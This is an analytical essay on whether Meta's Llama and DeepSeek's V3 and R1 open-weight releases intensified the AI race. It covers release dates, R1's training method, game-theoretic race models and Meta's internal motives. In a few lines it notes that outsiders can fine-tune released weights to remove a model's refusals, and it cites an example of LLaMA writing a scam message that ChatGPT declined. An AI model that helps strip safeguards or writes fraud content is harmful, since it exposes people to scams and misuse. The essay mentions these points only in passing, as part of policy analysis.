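# Open-Weight Releases from LLaMA to DeepSeek-R1 and Their Part in the AI Race

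## The releases, and what it means to intensify a race

Between February 2023 and January 2025, Meta, the American owner of Facebook, and DeepSeek, a Chinese company from Hangzhou, released capable language models to the public. Meta released the LLaMA series (later spelled Llama), and DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue text and answer questions. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, runs on one. American developers have mostly kept their strongest models on their own servers. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* credits Meta with helping to popularise open releases in 2023, and DeepSeek with drawing new attention to China's use of them in 2025.

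Many people believe these releases intensified competition between AI companies and between the United States and China, and some blame Meta and DeepSeek for it. Testing that belief requires defining some terms.

### Weights, and who holds them

A language model consists mostly of billions of numbers called weights, or parameters. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, so they hold what the model has learned. Developers use the number of parameters as a rough measure of a model's size, so "13B" means thirteen billion parameters. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without asking its developer. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on data they choose, for example to make it better at tax law or to remove its refusals.

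The developer of a closed model keeps the weights secret, and outsiders can use the model only through the developer's own service or a licensed host. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that the developer cannot recall them once they are released. The paper adds that licence terms do little to stop misuse, citing allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

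Open-weight is a weaker label than open-source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also has a definition for AI, which requires the training code and an account of the training data as well as the weights. Almost no releases meet it. In August 2026, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided the data information the definition requires. DeepSeek calls V3 "fully open-source", but Willison (2024), in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*, noted that the company described its 14.8 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training text only as high-quality and diverse. Meta disclosed more about the training data for the first LLaMA but required people to apply for access to the weights. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, published the composition of the data, including the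 67% from the CommonCrawl web archive and the 4.5% from Wikipedia.

The weights matter most for competition because they are the product of an expensive training run. Hardware still limits who can use them. The LLaMA model with 13 billion weights ran on a single graphics processor, the kind of chip that does most AI computing, but DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights and needs far more hardware.

### Distillation and reasoning models

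In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains a weaker model to reproduce them. This requires only the answers, so closed models can be distilled too. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have picked up some ability from them indirectly. They deny having deliberately included such text in the last phase of pre-training.

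A reasoning model has learned, largely through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), to work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI's o1 made the approach famous, but OpenAI did not publish its method. DeepSeek described a working version in detail.

Guo and colleagues began with the base version of V3 and gave it questions in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program could check. For each question the model wrote sixteen attempts. Each attempt earned a reward for a correct final answer and another for laying out its working in the required format; nobody graded the working itself. The training procedure then compared every attempt with its siblings:

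advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Without the format reward, if a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and four of sixteen attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt therefore scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with limits on how much the model can change at once.

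Over 10,400 such steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew much longer. The answers from this first version, R1-Zero, were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so the team made R1 by adding rounds of training on example answers and human preferences. They then distilled R1 into smaller models and released those too. Anyone who downloaded R1 could also read how to make something like it, which helps a competitor in a way that the model alone does not.

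### The dates

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, saying in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) that it was "publicly releasing" the model. But SiliconANGLE (2023) reported the same day that the licence ruled out commercial use and that Meta would grant access case by case. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, dates the leak of the weights to 3 March and the release of Llama 2, with openly downloadable weights, to 18 July.

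*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) offered the model of that name for research and commercial use. A year later, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) presented a model with 405 billion parameters, which Meta distributed as Llama 3.1.

DeepSeek (2024) announced V3 on 26 December, a day after the weights appeared without explanation. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a fraction of its weights (37 billion of 671 billion) for each token. Its licence is the least certain entry in the table. The *DeepSeek-V3* page on LLM Stats, a site that collects model specifications, lists both the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell a work freely, and a separate model licence. That fits the announcement of R1, where DeepSeek (2025) presented the plain MIT licence as a change and invited readers to "distill & commercialize freely".

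| Date | Event | Size | Licence | Nearest closed rival, on the developer's own account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2023 | Meta announces LLaMA | 7B to 65B | Research only, access by application | Chinchilla (DeepMind), PaLM (Google) |
| 3 March 2023 | LLaMA's weights leak | 7B to 65B | No permission from Meta | Chinchilla, PaLM |
| 18 July 2023 | Meta releases Llama 2 | 7B, 13B, 70B | Meta's own, permits commercial use | GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) |
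| 23 July 2024 | Meta releases Llama 3.1 405B | 405B | Meta's own, permits commercial use | GPT-4 (OpenAI) |
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek announces V3 | 671B, 37B active | MIT plus a model licence, permits commercial use | GPT-4o (OpenAI), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | 671B, 37B active | MIT | o1 (OpenAI) |

The last column needs some care because the developers chose the comparisons themselves, and the nearest rival was often some way behind the frontier, meaning the most capable models at the time. Llama 2 is the clearest case. Its 70B version came close to GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge (68.9 against 70.0), but fell well short of it on HumanEval, a test of programming (29.9 against 48.1). GPT-4 scored far higher than Llama 2 on both, with 86.4 on MMLU and 67.0 on HumanEval. The rivals in the first row were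 research models that the public could not use. In the Llama 2 paper, Touvron and colleagues conceded that the first LLaMA was not a suitable substitute for a finished product like ChatGPT.

By R1 the comparison had become much more ambitious, since OpenAI had released the full o1 only the month before. DeepSeek had also previewed R1 before releasing it. *Reasoning Revealed*, a news report on the preview, describes a web service with a limit of 50 messages a day and results comparable to those of o1's preview. The weights were not yet available, so DeepSeek was already a serious competitor in reasoning models before it released one openly. Some of the effects people attribute to the open release may therefore be due to DeepSeek's ability to build good reasoning models.

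### What was already under way

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, almost three months before Meta announced LLaMA. It launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, eleven days after the leak. Training a model of that class takes longer than eleven days, so the leak did not bring about GPT-4.

*Quo Vadis ChatGPT?* (2024), a review of language models for engineers, reverses the causation, saying that ChatGPT's release set off an "LLM race" between laboratories and companies and that this race produced the open models, including Llama. I would not rely on the exact sequence, because the review's list of open models includes BLOOM, which came out in mid-2022, before ChatGPT.

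Open models existed before LLaMA. Björkegren recounts that OpenAI published the weights of GPT-1, released GPT-2 in stages, and kept GPT-3 closed. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues list four open predecessors of LLaMA (OPT, GPT-NeoX, BLOOM and GLM) and judge none of them competitive with the best closed models.

The rivalry between governments also predated LLaMA. The United States had already restricted China's access to advanced AI chips in 2022. Meta and DeepSeek could therefore have intensified the race between companies or the one between countries, but not started either.

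### Three parts of race intensity

"Intensity" here covers three quantities: frontier speed, or how fast the best models improve; closeness, or how far the followers are behind the leader; and how much safety developers give up for speed, for instance by shortening tests or launching a model with known faults.

Closeness, frontier speed and safety can change separately. Suppose developer A will reach some capability in month 24 and developer B in month 36, and A plans three months of safety testing before launch. Someone then releases weights that save B six months of work. B now reaches the capability in month 30, which cuts the gap from twelve months to six. A still reaches it in month 24 and still tests for three months, so the race is closer but frontier speed and safety are unchanged. A may react by hurrying or by cutting its tests, but that would need separate evidence.

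Llama 2 looks like a case of this kind, at least in its direct effects. It gave every developer a free model close to GPT-3.5 on some tests, but it could not advance the frontier because GPT-4 was already more capable. Meta held back a fourth size, the 34B model, because it lacked the time to red-team it sufficiently, which means deliberately trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. One delayed model is weak evidence about Meta's habits, but a company's decision to release its weights does not determine how thoroughly it tests its models.

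Guo and colleagues warn that outsiders can fine-tune a public model in ways that compromise its protections. This risk of misuse would exist even if DeepSeek had no competitors, so it is not evidence of a more intense race.

### Two senses of compressed timelines

People often describe the worry as compressed timelines, which can mean either shorter leads between rivals or the earlier arrival of a capability. Leads shorten when, for example, developer B's delay behind developer A falls from twelve months to six. If the released weights had saved both developers six months, A would have reached the capability in month 18 rather than 24, and B in month 30 rather than 36. A's lead would still be twelve months.

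A developer with a shorter lead can't stop for long to fix a problem without being overtaken. When models arrive earlier, everyone who has to prepare for them, including legislators and safety researchers, has less time. Evidence for one effect is easy to mistake for evidence of the other. Özcan and colleagues describe open-weight models catching up with closed ones within a few months, which is evidence of short leads, but the closed models might have arrived on the same dates without any open competitor.

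### The claims to test

The first claim is that the releases caused competition to change. Assessing it means comparing what happened with what would have happened if Meta and DeepSeek had kept their weights private. Someone else might soon have released something similar, and DeepSeek would still have been a competitor with a closed R1.

The second claim, that the change was harmful, does not follow from the first, because competition also lowers prices. Björkegren cites two papers which find that customers can use open-weight models for 70 to 90% less than equally capable closed ones. The change was harmful on balance only if developers dropped safety work or the rest of the world lost time to prepare, and those losses outweighed such gains.

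The third claim is that the releasers are to blame. A developer might deserve little blame for a harmful release if the harm was hard to foresee, or if rivals chose to respond by cutting corners. Meta did not choose the leak of March 2023, though it had decided how widely to share the weights beforehand, and it chose to release Llama 2 four months later.

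## What formal models predict about open releases and racing

Economists and AI researchers have built small mathematical models of technology races, and several apply to developers that release their weights openly. These models make explicit the assumptions behind the claim that open releases intensify a race, and some equally plausible assumptions lead to the opposite conclusion. The models cannot show what effects LLaMA or R1 actually had.

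### Why a shorter lead can cost safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and some maximum. It then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, everyone suffers a disaster.

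A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 after a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the payoff is 1 minus a quantity called enmity. A team with zero enmity does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

When every team knows every other team's capability, the result is simple:

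safety of the leading team = its lead in capability ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

Suppose the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. The runner-up could win only by cutting its own safety below 0.3, and an AI with a 30% chance of working is worth 0.3 to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.5, which is also worth 0.3, so it gains nothing by cutting its safety. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would have a reason to cut its safety enough to win.

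Halving the lead to 0.15 lowers the leader's safety to 0.3 and raises the probability of disaster from 40% to 70%. The model does not include open releases, but weights that help the runner-up more than the leader would shorten the lead and so raise the risk, which is the worry about Meta's and DeepSeek's releases.

Released weights could also let more teams compete, which usually worsens the outcome in the model. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a newer model with a similar result, in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

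### Whether it helps to know a rival's strength

Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising result is that information raises the danger. If no team knows any capability, including its own, they all choose the same safety level, which is the maximum capability divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, again capped at 1. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning, but it also makes the AI riskier if the team would have won anyway. The formula gives the safety level at which these two effects balance.

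For a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 1, the paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A leader who can see a rival close behind has a reason to hurry, while a team that knows nothing about capabilities can only respond to the average case. The pattern has exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, adding teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams cut corners on safety and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race. When enmity between teams and the importance of capability are both low, making every team's capability public can be safer than having each team know only its own.

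Later work suggests that the general warning about information is too strong. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* finds that when states learn about their rivals, they may compete less if they discover that they are far apart, or harder if they discover that they are close. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes a model of two firms choosing how fast to advance, in which hidden capabilities make it harder to keep to a slower pace. The model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes a delay between a firm developing a capability and others being able to observe it.

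Rivals can learn what a developer is able to build from an open release or from a closed product that anyone can pay to test. The open release mostly adds information about how the model works. The effect of open weights on the size of the lead is therefore a more important source of danger than what they reveal about who is ahead.

Some evidence suggests that shortening the lead could make followers safer. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who lagged in a race game were more inclined to choose unsafe development. Participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. If companies behave similarly, helping a follower catch up might make the follower more careful and the leader less careful. But an idealised game is weak evidence about companies with staff, customers and regulators.

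States may behave differently. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models competition between states over a risky technology. In the model, a moderately hostile state that is behind uses the technology only if it catches up with the leader. Helping that state catch up could therefore lead it to deploy the risky technology sooner. The prediction changes when the rivals are highly hostile.

The main limitation of Armstrong and colleagues' result is that it assumes one decisive winner. Between 2023 and 2025, several developers sold strong models at the same time, and a company that came second could still make money. The model applies better if developers believed a decisive stage was near and acted on that belief. It also does not include calendar time, so it cannot predict whether that stage would come sooner.

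### Openness and the option of pausing

Bostrom applied this reasoning directly to openness in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), a verbal argument without equations. By openness he mainly meant promptly releasing source code and freely publishing algorithms and scientific ideas.

He argued that if every developer has the same algorithms, the remaining differences come mostly from computing power and data, so more developers can work near the frontier and the leader's advantage shrinks. In his example, a safety method needs six more months of work after the rest of an advanced AI is ready. A developer with a one-year lead can do that work and still be first, but one with a two-month lead would be overtaken by someone less careful and might lose its influence over what happens next.

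A short lead also discourages safety measures that make the product worse. If a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a large lead can use it without falling behind.

Bostrom was less confident about how openness affects the speed of frontier progress. A single developer that becomes more open probably speeds up progress, because others can build on its work and spend less effort repeating it. The effect of a general rule or norm of openness is ambiguous, since companies might invest less in ideas they cannot keep to themselves. He also cited an economic model in which even one philanthropic developer can slow growth by crowding out commercial research. He expected openness to have only a modest effect on speed and thought closer competition mattered more.

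In his account, openness also has safety benefits. Outsiders can examine a system and may be less inclined than its builders to believe it is safe. They may also care more about safety than about making the system stronger. Developers who expect to share the gains even if someone else wins have less reason to put speed before safety, which would lower what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity.

This last benefit depends on which future releases people expect. A developer that opens its early models and closes its later ones has not promised to share anything important. *The IAEA Solution* describes a more demanding arrangement, in which the leading state shares technical discoveries and the lagging state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. Meta and DeepSeek let people download their weights without asking other developers for any such restraint.

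Bostrom's argument fits some parts of the releases better than others. The R1 paper, which explains how to train a reasoning model, is close to the openness he had in mind. Releasing weights goes further in one respect, because it gives rivals the results of the developer's past spending on computing and data. It does not give them the chips for the next training run, so a rival may catch up with the released model and still fall behind the next one.

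He also allowed that early openness might do little harm. If the information would have spread before the final stage of the race anyway, releasing it now does not shorten the leader's lead at that stage. So even if his mechanism is right, the effect of a release depends partly on whether a rival would have obtained a substitute without it.

### Why open models might discourage racing

Jessica Taylor reached a different conclusion in *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?* (2024), a blog post with a simple model of a closed developer's revenue. Let x be the training cost of the best open model and y the higher training cost of a closed one. The function f gives the value of a model to a customer per day, so customers value the two models at f(x) and f(y). Nobody will pay more for the closed model than the difference, because the open one is free. With n identical customers over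 m days, the closed developer earns:

revenue = nm(f(y) − f(x))

A better open model increases f(x) and reduces revenue. Racing, however, depends on the extra revenue from building the next model, and that depends on whether the open model has overtaken the product already on sale.

Suppose the old closed model is worth $1.00 a day to each customer, the new one would be worth $1.50, and the best open model is worth $0.40. The developer earns $0.60 per customer from the old model and would earn $1.10 from the new one, so it gains $0.50 by upgrading. If the open model's value rises to $0.80, these earnings fall to $0.20 and $0.70, and the gain is still $0.50.

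If the open model improves to $1.20, customers stop paying for the old closed model, and the new one earns only $0.30. The gain from upgrading falls from $0.50 to $0.30. For a million customers over a year, it falls from $182.5 million to $109.5 million, so an upgrade that costs $150 million would be worth building before the open release but not after it.

Taylor concluded that better open models either reduce the incentive to race or leave it unchanged. The post compares this to intellectual property law, which encourages people to create by letting them charge for their work.

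The result depends on strong simplifications, many of which Taylor listed. It assumes one closed developer selling to identical customers, and it leaves out the cost of running a model and uncertainty about future open releases. Most importantly, it assumes that an open model does not make the next closed model any cheaper to build.

Replies to the post focused on that last omission. A company or government can study an open model and catch up at lower cost. In the example above, if the release cut the cost of the upgrade from $150 million to $90 million, the upgrade would again be worth building, even with the smaller gain of $109.5 million. The sign of the effect then depends on whether the release reduces costs by more than it reduces revenue.

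Prestige can also work against Taylor's result. A developer may want to have the best open model because this attracts attention or future customers. When a rival publishes a better one, the developer then has a reason to release its next model sooner, even if its current model earns nothing both before and after the rival's release. One reply also suggested that founders are unusually sure of their own success, so poor expected profits might take a long time to slow them down.

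The strongest objection to Taylor's model is that a government that cares about military or economic power may want to be ahead of another country even if it cannot make money from AI. Lower prices hardly weaken that motive. A government that had stopped trying to catch up might start spending again if an open model brought its researchers close to the frontier. Taylor's model may therefore be right about companies but of little use for understanding competition between the United States and China.

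### Innovating to escape competition

Economists have long disagreed about whether competition encourages innovation. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) offered a model in which it can either encourage or discourage innovation. Like Taylor, they compared a firm's profit before and after an innovation. Competition encourages innovation if it reduces the profit before innovating by more than the profit after, which they call the escape-competition effect.

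Suppose instead that two closed developers have equally good models worth $1.00 a day, and they avoid a price war well enough for each to earn $0.20 per customer. Either could build the $1.50 model and charge $0.50, the difference in value between it and the rival's model. Upgrading would gain the developer $0.30, because it would give up the $0.20 it already earns.

Now someone releases an open model worth $1.00. Neither developer can charge anything for its old model, but one that upgrades can still earn $0.50 from its new model. The gain from upgrading rises from $0.30 to $0.50, so the open release increases the incentive to race. If the open model were worth $1.20, the gain would fall back to $0.30, and an even better open model would discourage upgrading. In this example, the incentive is strongest when the open model matches the products on sale.

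The model in the paper has two firms in each industry. They are either level or one step apart, and each decides how much to spend on research. Let p be the profit of a firm that is one step ahead, and let c measure competition, from 0.5 when level firms collude fully to 1 when they do not collude at all. A follower can also copy the leader without spending anything, at a rate h. If L is the research effort of a firm that is level with its rival, then:

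L = √(h² + 2cp) − h

research effort of a follower = √(h² + L² + 2p) − h − L

With p = 0.5 and h = 0.2, raising competition from 0.5 to 1 increases the effort of each level firm from 0.53 to 0.82 and reduces a follower's effort from 0.42 to 0.29. A follower earns nothing in either case, but stiffer competition reduces what it can expect to earn after catching up.

Overall innovation can therefore rise with competition and then fall, in an upside-down U. Aghion and colleagues found this pattern in data on 311 London-listed firms in seventeen industries between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often they were cited, and competition by profit margins. The curve was steeper in industries whose firms were technologically close. They also used privatisations and other policy changes to check that competition was affecting innovation and not just the other way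 round. However, the data describe British industry several decades ago and do not cover a competitor giving away its best product.

Releasing weights resembles raising the copying rate h at least as much as it resembles increasing competition. Easier copying reduces the effort of tied firms, because any lead they win will not last. But it also helps followers catch up sooner, and in this model only tied firms advance the frontier.

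With p = 0.5 and full competition, making copying easier first speeds up the frontier and then slows it down. The formulas give a frontier speed of 0.38 steps per unit of time when h is 0.2, 0.44 when h is 0.6, and 0.29 when h is 3. The exact numbers have no meaning for AI, and the assumption that a firm in the lead stops innovating describes OpenAI poorly. Still, the calculation shows that weaker rewards for each company do not necessarily slow progress.

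Taylor's result and the escape-competition effect are compatible because they apply to different markets. Open models are more likely to discourage investment when one closed developer is well ahead and the open model overtakes its existing product. They are more likely to encourage investment when several closed developers are evenly matched and earning comfortable profits, or when the release makes further research much cheaper.

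### Why a trailing developer would open its model

The models so far take an open release as given. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) examines when a developer would choose one. Each developer has a position that measures its scientific progress. A developer that opens its model gains from outside contributions, reputation and easier recruitment, but its rivals also gain because they can use what it has published.

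Developers in this model want to do well relative to their best competitor:

payoff = own position − position of the best rival

A developer opens its model if it gains more from doing so than its best rival does. Suppose three developers are at positions 10, 9 and 6. If the third opens its model and gains 1, while the leader gains 0.2 and the runner-up gains 0.6, the new positions are 10.2, 9.6 and 7.

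The release improves the trailing developer's payoff from −4 to −3.2, so opening is a good decision for it. The release also shrinks the leader's lead over the runner-up from 1 to 0.6, because the runner-up learns more from it than the leader does. The trailing developer need not intend this effect, and it remains well behind.

The leader, by contrast, would keep its model closed. If it opened the model, gained 1 and gave the runner-up 1.5, its lead would fall from 1 to 0.5. Mladenovic and colleagues think this is the usual pattern, because leaders can learn little from a weaker developer's work, but releasing it can still bring that developer outside help and a better reputation.

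The model's account of a trailing developer's release fits Llama 2, which Meta released when GPT-4 was clearly stronger. It fits R1 less well, because DeepSeek claimed results comparable to o1's and published a method that OpenAI had kept secret. Rivals may have had more to learn from R1 than the model predicts.

The model holds each developer's internal research progress fixed, so no developer responds to a smaller lead by spending more, hiring faster or shortening safety tests. The frontier moves from 10 to 10.2 only because the example assumes that the leader learns 0.2 from the release. The model can therefore help predict how close developers will be, but not how fast the frontier will move. Its measure of social welfare is total scientific progress, so faster progress counts as a benefit even if developers have no time to make the results safe.

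*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines openness from the position of an established developer that sells access to its model to a company building an application on it. A rival developer later offers an alternative. Openness here covers documentation, tools and permissions as well as weights. It makes the established developer's model easier to adapt, but some of what that developer publishes also makes the rival's model easier to adapt.

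The application company meanwhile learns how to work with the first model, and most of that experience is useless with another one. The established developer's best level of openness depends on how strong this learning is. In one of the paper's numerical examples, full openness is 1.5. When learning has a strength of 0.1, the developer chooses full openness and a high fee, and accepts that its customer will leave. At 0.2, keeping the customer is worthwhile, so the developer restricts openness to 0.33. At 0.25, it cuts its fee and raises openness to 1.29, because heavier use now gives the customer enough experience to stay.

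A developer may thus become less open when it starts trying to keep its customers, and more open again if their experience with its model ties them to it. Xu and colleagues note that forcing full openness can backfire, because the developer may give up on keeping the customer and charge more in the meantime. They hold the models' capability fixed, so closeness between developers here means how easily a customer can switch from one to the other. Two developers can be close in this sense even if one has a much better model in its laboratory.

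### Predictions for each part of race intensity

The formal models mostly agree that open releases bring competitors closer together, but this is weak evidence because several of them assume it. Finding out whether it happened requires measuring the gap between open and closed AI models. The formal models' disagreement about how releases affect the pace of frontier development is more useful, because the answer depends on how close the leading companies already were and how much the releases reduced the cost of building the next model.

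| Model | Frontier speed | Closeness | Safety given up for speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | No prediction | Takes the lead as given; weights that mainly help the runner-up would shorten it | More as the lead shrinks, unless enmity is low enough for full safety |
| Bostrom | Probably somewhat faster after one developer opens up; unclear for a general rule | Closer | More, partly offset by outside safety work and trust |
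| Taylor | Same or weaker incentive for a closed developer to upgrade | Assumes a better open model | No prediction |
| Aghion and colleagues | Faster or slower, depending on competition and ease of copying | Stronger competition widens the average gap; easier copying narrows it | No prediction |
| Mladenovic and colleagues | No prediction, because research effort is fixed | Closer at the top if the runner-up learns more than the leader | No prediction |
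| Xu and colleagues | No prediction, because capability is fixed | Customers can switch more easily, unless their experience ties them to one model | No prediction |

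## What Meta and DeepSeek knew and intended

Mladenovic and colleagues' model predicts that a trailing developer will release its weights because this improves its own position, even if rivals benefit too. Whether Meta and DeepSeek had such motives has to be judged from what their leaders wrote and said. The record is lopsided because a copyright lawsuit made some of Meta's private messages public, while most of the evidence about DeepSeek comes from a few conversations with its founder, Liang Wenfeng. These sources can be used to learn about the leaders' aims and expectations, but not to measure how a release affected other developers. They are also incomplete, since people do not write down all their motives.

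### How LLaMA got out

In February 2023, Meta let researchers at institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations apply for access to LLaMA, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, a news summary of the leak. Meta argued that few researchers had the resources to train or run such large models. In its announcement, quoted by The Verge, the company said this limited outsiders' ability to find out why the models produced biased, toxic or false text. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes the company as saying that the restrictive licence was partly meant to prevent misuse.

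Approved applicants downloaded the weights as files. From then on, Meta depended largely on each of them to keep to the licence.

On Friday 3 March, a member of 4chan, an anonymous message board, posted a torrent of the model. A torrent lets people download pieces of a file from one another, so there is no central copy for the owner to delete. CyberScoop reported that someone filed a request on Meta's page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to add the torrent link there. Other users uploaded the weights to GitHub and to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

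Meta sent takedown requests, including a notice to GitHub in which it called a user's copy an unauthorised distribution that infringed its copyright. That copy went offline. Such requests could remove copies from websites but not from people's own computers.

Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson told Vice that some people had tried to get around the approval process, and that the company still believed its strategy balanced responsibility and openness. According to Vice, this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public, so Meta had no close precedent to learn from. The takedown requests make it unlikely that Meta wanted the leak, although two American senators later put the word "leak" in quotation marks.

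### What Meta could foresee

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led a subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. On 6 June 2023 they wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They called the LLaMA leak predictable and charged that Meta "appears to have failed to conduct any meaningful risk assessment" although wide distribution was a realistic possibility (Hawley and Blumenthal 2023).

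The senators based the charge on Meta's published documents. The LLaMA paper and its model card contained little about testing or preventing abuse, apart from measurements of bias, whereas OpenAI had published much more about the risks of GPT-4. The senators also gave an example in which ChatGPT refused to write a note whose sender pretends to be someone's son and asks for money, but LLaMA wrote it.

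The claim that Meta should have expected a leak is fairly strong, because it gave copyable files to people at many organisations and a single careless or rebellious recipient could leak them. The claim that Meta made no serious risk assessment is weaker, because companies do not publish everything they do. The senators did not know what assessments Meta had carried out, so they made that their first question. They also asked how many researchers Meta had approved.

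They asked for answers by 15 June. Meta's reply, if it sent one, does not seem to be public. The closest public substitute is the March statement in which the spokesperson defended the release strategy without describing any assessment.

The senators were concerned about spam, fraud, malware, harassment and privacy violations. They did not accuse Meta of intensifying a race. They warned that concentrating AI expertise in a few companies could stifle competition, and praised open-source AI as a possible remedy. Their letter therefore supports the view that Meta should have foreseen misuse, but not that it should have foreseen a closer or faster race.

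Bostrom also raised that worry in 2017, six years before LLaMA, in a published argument that openness shortens the leader's lead. Someone at Meta could have applied it to the release, but no document shows that anyone did.

By the time Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, it had watched LLaMA spread across the internet. It had also received the senators' letter six weeks earlier, which asked, among other things, whether it had changed its policies. Meta can't have been surprised that Llama 2 spread widely, since this time it intended the model to be widely used.

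Meta's decision to hold back the 34B version suggests that it had also become more careful about misuse. So in July 2023 it did more to prepare for losing control of the weights, which it accepted would happen.

### Why Meta chose openness

Zuckerberg gave his fullest public explanation of Meta's open releases in "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", an open letter published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. His main commercial argument was that Meta does not make its money by selling access to AI models, so giving one away costs it much less than it would cost OpenAI. He also did not want Meta's products to depend on another company's closed system, the way its phone apps depended on Apple's rules. He argued that if many outside developers used Llama, they would improve the tools around it, and Meta would benefit.

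Hawley and Blumenthal noted in 2023 that Meta's chief AI scientist had already described open models as key to the company's commercial success.

Zuckerberg also expected AI development to remain so competitive that releasing any one model would give away little advantage over the next best. In response to people who wanted to keep American models from China, he argued that closing them would not work, because China is good at espionage and a model's weights fit on a small portable drive. He thought secrecy would mostly put the United States and its allies at a disadvantage.

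The espionage argument is a good reply to the claim that closed models are safe from theft, but a less convincing reason to publish them. Theft can fail or take months, and the thief has reasons to keep the model secret, whereas a public release makes it available to companies worldwide on the same day. Whether or not the argument is sound, Zuckerberg had considered Chinese access to Meta's models and accepted it.

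*Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024), an AFP report in The Star, mentions sceptics who thought Meta had come late to AI and wanted to open up the field with a free model. Mladenovic and colleagues attribute a similar motive to a trailing developer. This motive is also consistent with everything in Zuckerberg's letter, because a company that earns its money elsewhere can afford to drive down the price of its rivals' product.

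But Zuckerberg wrote in the same letter that he expected Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry starting the following year. If they had, Meta would have been publishing models that even the leading developers could learn from.

### The messages in *Kadrey v. Meta*

The private record of what Meta knew and intended comes from a lawsuit that the novelist Richard Kadrey, the comedian Sarah Silverman and other writers brought against the company for training Llama on their books. According to the case summary in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), Meta tried to license books from publishers, found this harder than expected, and downloaded collections from "shadow libraries", websites that offer books free regardless of copyright.

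In January 2025 the court unsealed internal Meta messages. TechCrunch's *Meta execs obsessed over beating OpenAI’s GPT-4 internally, court filings reveal* (2025) quotes an October 2023 message from Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice president for generative AI, to the researcher Hugo Touvron. Al-Dahle said that their goal had to be GPT-4 and that Meta had 64,000 graphics processors on the way. He wrote, "We need to learn how to build frontier and win this race." He dismissed Mistral, a French developer of open models, as "peanuts". TechCrunch concluded that Meta's AI leaders cared far more about OpenAI and Anthropic than about other open developers.

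Al-Dahle clearly saw himself as racing. His messages show why Meta wanted a stronger model, but not why it would publish the weights, since he could have written the same words at a company that kept its models closed. He also wrote them three months after Llama 2, when Meta was developing Llama 3, so they are only indirect evidence about the earlier releases.

The release of ChatGPT, a closed product, set off a scramble at Meta to catch up. The Verge's *Inside Meta's race to beat OpenAI* recounts a New York Times report of a frantic search for training data inside the company. Executives discussed buying the publisher Simon & Schuster, and one thought only the volume of data kept Meta from matching ChatGPT.

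In an undated email, Meta product director Sony Theakanath told Joelle Pineau, who led AI research, that LibGen was essential for reaching state-of-the-art results. LibGen is a large library of pirated books. Theakanath also claimed, based on word of mouth, that OpenAI and Mistral were using it. Neither company has said whether it did. After the question went up to "MZ", presumably Zuckerberg, Meta's generative AI team received permission to use the library for Llama 3.

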